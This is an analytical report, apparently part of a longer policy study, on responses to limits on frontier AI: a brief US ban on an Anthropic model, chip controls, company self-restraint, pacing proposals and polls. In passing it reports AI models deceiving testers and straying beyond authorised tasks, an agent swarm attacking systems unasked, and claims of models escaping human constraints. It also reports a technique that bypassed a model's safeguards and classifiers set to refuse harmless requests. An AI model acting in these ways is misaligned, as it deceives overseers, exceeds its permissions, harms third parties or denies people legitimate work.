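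The government relaxed the order in stages, allowing selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifting the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government tests.

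*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, attributes the reversal to similar abilities being available elsewhere. That probably weakened the government's case, but Anthropic had also fixed the fault and made lasting promises by then, so officials may have reversed the decision because they had got what they wanted.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had still not published the framework in October.

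### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

Published accounts give no figure for the sales Anthropic lost because of the June order. In its prospectus, the company warns of damage to its reputation from the order and says that the government could do the same again. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that the prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to an earlier dispute, in which President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models.

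A rough estimate is possible. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and about $11.4 billion in the second. That is about $126 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. The older Opus and Sonnet models stayed on sale throughout. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Opus $25. Suppose, for illustration, that customers would have spent a quarter of their money on Fable 5 and did the same work with Opus at half the price. Anthropic then lost

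$2.4 billion × ¼ × ½ = $0.3 billion,

less than 3 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The true figure could be lower, because customers had had only three days to move their work to Fable 5. It would be higher if some of them left for competitors and stayed there.

Forecasts of Anthropic's value changed little, except in the pessimistic case. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, kept its median forecast of the company's annual revenue rate in May 2027 at $93 billion, but lowered the chance of a share sale by then from about 88 to 78 per cent. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value three months after the sale fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. FutureSearch records that Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the most likely date in its forecast. These are one company's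 forecasts, but they fit the estimate of lost sales. Investors could therefore treat a ban of under three weeks as a warning about future orders rather than a serious loss of income.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, which shows how quickly a government can enforce a limit on a company under its jurisdiction. A treaty would depend on the United States and China both being willing to issue such orders and keep them in force for years. In this case, the American government relented in under three weeks.

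### How other governments reacted

Foreign governments lost access without any say in the decision. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the British MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns complained that "a foreign government" had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune (2026).

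When the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on June 17, five days after the order, they mostly asked for access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks led by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on supplying the best models through "trusted partners". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' "mutual interest" for European citizens and companies to use the best AI models safely (The National, 2026).

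An international project that shared its models could meet this request, but a ban on frontier training could not. Under a ban, existing models would still be available if their owners were allowed to sell them abroad. After June 2026, a guaranteed supply that depended on the American government alone would probably attract fewer countries than before.

Some governments were also funding their own AI, but most of the spending that commentators linked to the shutdown had begun earlier. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a rush towards sovereign AI. Yet Canada launched its $2.3 billion national strategy on June 4, eight days before the order (Build Fast with AI, 2026). The European Commission had already proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of its laws would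 rate the independence of cloud and AI systems on four levels so that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public work (German Marshall Fund, *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*). Britain announced sovereign AI measures at London Tech Week at about the time of the shutdown, which *UK Sovereign AI* (University of Bristol, 2026) calls a warning shot.

The shutdown therefore strengthened the case for plans that already existed, much as the American halt to new enrichment contracts did for European plants in 1974. It did not settle who would pay for them. Euronews (2026) reports that European capitals were far from agreeing on how much to spend on reducing their dependence. The sums are also small compared with the cost of replacing an American frontier model. Canada's whole strategy is worth about what Anthropic spends on compute in three weeks.

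### Chip controls and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times as Nvidia designed slower chips to comply with them. In April 2025 it began to require licences for one of these chips, the H20. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips. This is one of the clearest cases of investment stranded by a rule on AI. Nvidia obeyed the controls but lobbied against them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure. Within a few months, the American government agreed to allow H20 sales again.

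By then the Chinese government was less eager for its companies to buy Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government was giving up available chips so that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would find customers. It put domestic supply ahead of the cost of computing, much like the states that built enrichment plants at a loss to avoid relying on foreign fuel.

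Huawei's chips now handle a substantial part of the live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This work is inference, which is easier to move to a new chip than training a large model. Huawei also produces far less computing power than Nvidia, so Chinese developers still depend partly on smuggled chips.

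Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which the controls on sales did not prevent. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

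Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Waiting a year instead of six months for each new model could nearly double the present lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. But the estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and the rule allows licences and had been in force for only about two weeks by early December.

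Companies can also use distillation to get around a shortage of chips. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of copying American models this way on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a company held to a low limit on training would have a strong reason to distil any larger model it could still access.

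Four years of chip controls have slowed Chinese developers but have not persuaded China to give up frontier AI, and they may have made it more determined to have its own chips. China never agreed to these limits, which the United States imposed to keep its own lead. A treaty that also stopped American companies would offer China something in return. China's response to the chip controls is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to such a treaty, but better evidence of how it would react if a group of states tried to impose a limit on it without its agreement.

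### Restraint that companies chose

Companies have also limited themselves, usually at low cost. The main exception was Anthropic's commitment, in its safety policy from 2023, to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its rivals are close enough that a six-month pause could have erased the lead on which its prices partly depend. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, without ever having had to carry it out. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

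Anthropic has accepted smaller commercial disadvantages on its own. Before releasing Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and it deliberately set those safeguards to refuse many harmless requests. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic said this carried "real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz says the data policy contributed to the company's slower growth in the third quarter, but no published figures isolate its effect.

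Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may prove more expensive. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The contract it had awarded Anthropic in 2025 was worth at most $200 million, or 0.25% of the company's current annualised revenue. Anthropic could lose more if defence contractors and other customers also avoid it. The company did not give way, which shows that a company will sometimes risk losing a large customer over a limit it cares about. But this limit concerned two uses of its models and did not slow their development.

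Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the new model second in the world. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales of a better model and part of what it had spent on GPT-6.1, but hardly any of its competitive position. This is good evidence that a leading company will accept a short delay when its own tests go badly.

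Moonshot gave up part of an ability. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

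(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 per cent.

The company seems to have lost little commercially by this, since most customers don't need a model that attacks computers. Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December the same model led the open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's general ranking.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, commits them to even less. The government uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just the systems that proponents of a reserved tier want to prevent. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Neither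 deadline has passed, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have complied.

The work will cost these companies a trivial part of their budgets. Meta signed the accord although it had refused the European code, perhaps because the accord is not tied to a law with fines. The reported commitments do not limit the size of any training run, so a company's signature is almost no evidence of whether it would accept such a limit.

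### The missing case of a closed frontier

None of these limits has permanently stopped a leading company or state from developing frontier AI. The June order came closest for a company, but it left Anthropic free to develop its next model and ended after 19 days. If a permanent ban cut Anthropic's valuation by a tenth, shareholders would lose about 600 times the illustrative loss of $0.3 billion. A company that tolerates a few weeks' delay may therefore still fight a permanent halt as hard as it can. Chip controls have lasted for years, but they bind a country that was already behind.

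Existing limits could also make companies look more hostile to a treaty than they would be. Most of these limits bind some competitors and not others, and much of what a company fears is that its rivals will overtake it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors in less regulated regions (Zhou, *The China Clause*, 2026). A treaty that also bound those competitors would remove part of this objection, but the company would still have to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered.

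## What governments, companies, researchers and the public say they would accept

Much of the remaining evidence on how people would respond to a permanent halt at the frontier comes from their own statements. These are easy to make, and most concern AI rules in general. But they show which losses each party fears, and a few were made in response to a specific number.

### The American government

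Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He rejected global governance again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy would hold back the technology's benefits. That month the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, which can only assess evidence. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2. Since the United States opposed even an advisory panel, it seems very unlikely to let an international body take over frontier training.

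American officials' main stated concern is losing their lead over China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, the United States would lose part of its defences as well as income if frontier training were banned.

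Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, which does not rule out a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would start as such a bargain, but it would also create a technical body with power over American laboratories, and his objection would apply to that body.

Congress may become more willing to regulate AI. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published after the November elections by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI rules but that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and approving a treaty takes two thirds of the Senate. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers had also grown impatient with the people who run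 AI companies. That impatience could make them readier to restrict the companies but less inclined to adopt a plan written by a chief executive.

### China, India and equal access

China's government calls for more international governance of AI, but mostly to widen access to the technology. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Because both proposals object to exclusion, a cap that left American companies with larger models than any Chinese developer could lawfully train would conflict with them directly.

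In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. A government that believes these warnings has more reason to accept a costly agreement. But an essay in a party journal does not bind the government, and China was still building its own chip industry to escape American controls when the essay appeared.

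India and many other developing countries object that they have too little AI and would judge a reserved tier by whether it kept them permanently behind. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", which he described as short of computing power, talent, data and money. India made access a main theme of the New Delhi summit a year later. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN in July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

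These governments have therefore said, in effect, what they would want in return, and an international project could provide much of it by sharing its models and computing power. Sharing would not address the objection Homi Bhabha raised in 1956, that an international agency would decide how fast India's nuclear programme could grow.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, presents the country as an honest broker and wants to use its G20 presidency to reach a global agreement on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He hopes for a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). He proposes the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Almost any government could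 sign up to this, because it does not require anyone to stop training a model. Disagreements would begin when negotiators had to decide which models humans could no longer control.

### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached their first AI agreement of the autumn during Xi's state visit to the United States in September. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The White House said the sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

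ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some observers compared it to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before they first limited their strategic missiles.

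On November 11 Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", which probably explains why they could agree, since neither country has to give up a product, a training run or a chip to keep an officer in charge of a major operation.

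The published terms include no limit on training, no inspections and no joint project. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that the two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far the two governments have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to avoid one especially frightening use of it, while each continues to develop the technology as fast as it can.

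### Amodei's plan and its supporters

The leaders of the main American companies have gone further in their public statements than their government has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

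He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States and its allies try to coordinate with China. Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical abilities, "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

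Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest labs as now putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost", though none of them said how large a cost.

On November 30, Amodei set out possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

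Anthropic will start by voluntarily waiting 14 days, at most a quarter of what the law would require. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

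Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares present models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground, but accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Proposals for a reserved tier rest on a similar belief about AI. Anthropic would lose a great deal by accepting that belief, and Amodei has not said what evidence would convince him.

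OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, comes closer to defining a cap on capability. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman also said that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. He and Brockman consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal would therefore reserve the next level of capability only until a developer had met the conditions for reaching it.

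### Why a company might accept a delay and refuse a ban

A rough calculation shows how different these rules are for a company. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, if every developer had to wait 75 days once and this delayed all profits by 75 days, the present value of those profits would fall by about 2 per cent. For a company worth $1.8 trillion, the value investors expected for Anthropic in October, that is roughly $35 billion.

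The wait would cost more if it recurred with every generation of models. A generation that now takes six months would take eight or nine, so three years of progress would take four to four and a half. Profits from models that developers would otherwise have in three years would lose between 9 and 13 per cent of their present value. These figures are probably too high, because Amodei's wait would stop a company only from using the new model in research. The company could still sell that model and keep working with older ones.

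A permanent ban would be far more expensive. Anthropic would have to raise its sales to four to six times their present level, with models no better than today's, to justify even its May valuation.

If only one company had to delay, its rivals could overtake it. This explains why Amodei wants a law, and why he and his competitors could sincerely support a mandatory delay that they would not adopt alone. A shared delay would also keep the leading companies ahead, whereas a fixed cap on training would let the others catch up.

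American law could impose the 90-day wait only on companies within its reach. That wait is about half of the six to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China. The controls mean American companies would lose less under the plan, but they also make it harder for China to support.

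### Sacks's objection and the money spent against limits

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses making small custom models cannot. A team of 100 safety specialists might cost $50 million a year, which is 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's current sales but would be half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales.

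In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

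He objects to a fixed threshold because it will apply to more companies every year, and he has a point about the trend. A well-funded start-up can afford a training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs between $12 million and $56 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. The Centre for the Governance of AI projects that more than a hundred models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would affect more companies much sooner.

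The charge of capture also affects how much the companies' support counts as evidence. If a rule would help the leading companies by burdening smaller rivals, the leaders' support for it doesn't show that they would accept a loss. Anthropic would probably lose something under Amodei's plan, since a government could block its training runs, but it would lose much more under a reserved tier.

Dario Amodei's proposals have so far met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Vice President Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (*AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, TechRadar). Yet eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only the voluntary White House accord.

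Parts of the industry have been paying to prevent limits on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework in place of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored his state's AI safety law. Meta set up its own political funds. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

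Brockman can oppose state laws and support a shared limit on superintelligence without contradicting himself, but Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules than any federal law. Companies that agree on the need for limits may still spend heavily to defeat each other's version of them. Anthropic spends about $110 million a day on compute, and Leading the Future's receipts for a whole year would cover little more than a day of that. Companies that faced a ban on frontier training could therefore afford a far larger campaign.

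### Employees and researchers

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They want to be able to slow down if necessary, but they do not ask for a halt, and a person who expects never to use the tools could sign.

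The number of signers is large for a workforce whose pay depends on the companies' success. If all of them were technical staff, they would make up more than a fifth of the top companies' technical workforce, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 5,000. But some signers probably do other jobs, people chose whether to sign, and nobody knows how many read the letter and declined. Some staff would go further than the letter. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

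For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers must not cross.

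Twenty-five people cannot represent a profession, and the interviews took place before most of the advances of 2026. Still, the interviews show that a researcher can consider the danger severe and doubt that a fixed line would help. Open letters tend to merge opinions on these two questions.

A much larger survey found no majority for slowing down. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", the answer closest to a ban on frontier training. The assumption removed the fear that a rival would gain from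 a delay, yet most respondents still did not choose a slower rate. The July letter suggests that opinion may have changed since, but not by how much.

### Opinion polls

The public is more willing than researchers to slow or forbid the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed American adults in autumn 2025. ControlAI, a British campaign group whose leader, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, commissioned a YouGov poll of British adults in January 2025. Gallup worked on its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technological competition with China. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans about a pause in April 2023.

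| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result | Cost named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development | None |
| ControlAI and YouGov, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw smarter-than-human AI | 60% in favour | None |
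| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% would keep the rules; 9% preferred speed | Slower development |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Whether to pause certain kinds of AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against | None |

Both campaign groups had an interest in finding high support, and the American 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first. Many of those who want proof first might accept Altman's moving limit. The wording of the question also matters. Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent support for a pause, compared with the 58 to 61 per cent YouGov had found using other versions of the question.

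Gallup's question is the most useful of the four because it includes a drawback, developing AI "more slowly", which four fifths of respondents accepted. But that could mean a delay of a few weeks. Respondents did not have to consider a ban lasting decades, a fall in the value of their pensions or the possibility that China would not comply. They were also choosing whether to keep safety rules, which are easier to support than a prohibition.

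### How support changes when a price appears

Majorities like these can shrink when a survey states the cost, an effect better studied in climate policy. In a 2018 AP-NORC Center survey, 57 per cent of Americans said they would pay an extra dollar a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 28 per cent said they would pay an extra ten dollars. The AI polls resemble a version of that question with no amount stated.

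Voters in Washington State voted down a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019), by Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor, estimates that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points, and that resistance to higher energy prices explains the opposition in an average precinct. If a campaign against a reserved tier had the same effect, British support for a ban would fall from 60 to 40 per cent, while support for safety rules in Gallup's poll would still be 60 per cent.

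That comparison may be too pessimistic. A carbon tax raises everyone's bills, while the first losses from a halt would fall on a few companies and their investors, and customers could keep using existing models. But opponents of a halt could tell voters that China would cheat or that patients would wait longer for cures, which could persuade even people who don't care about the companies' profits.

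Governments' public statements are also hard to use as predictions, because a government can reject an idea in general and still accept a particular bargain, especially with another government when both expect to help write it. American officials rejected global governance of AI in September 2025, then agreed to a dialogue with China a year later without retracting their earlier statements. General agreement is likewise less useful for predicting which specific limits a government or company would accept. Britain, China and the leading companies all say that humans must stay in control of AI, but none of them has publicly accepted a numerical limit above which its own developers would have to stop training permanently.
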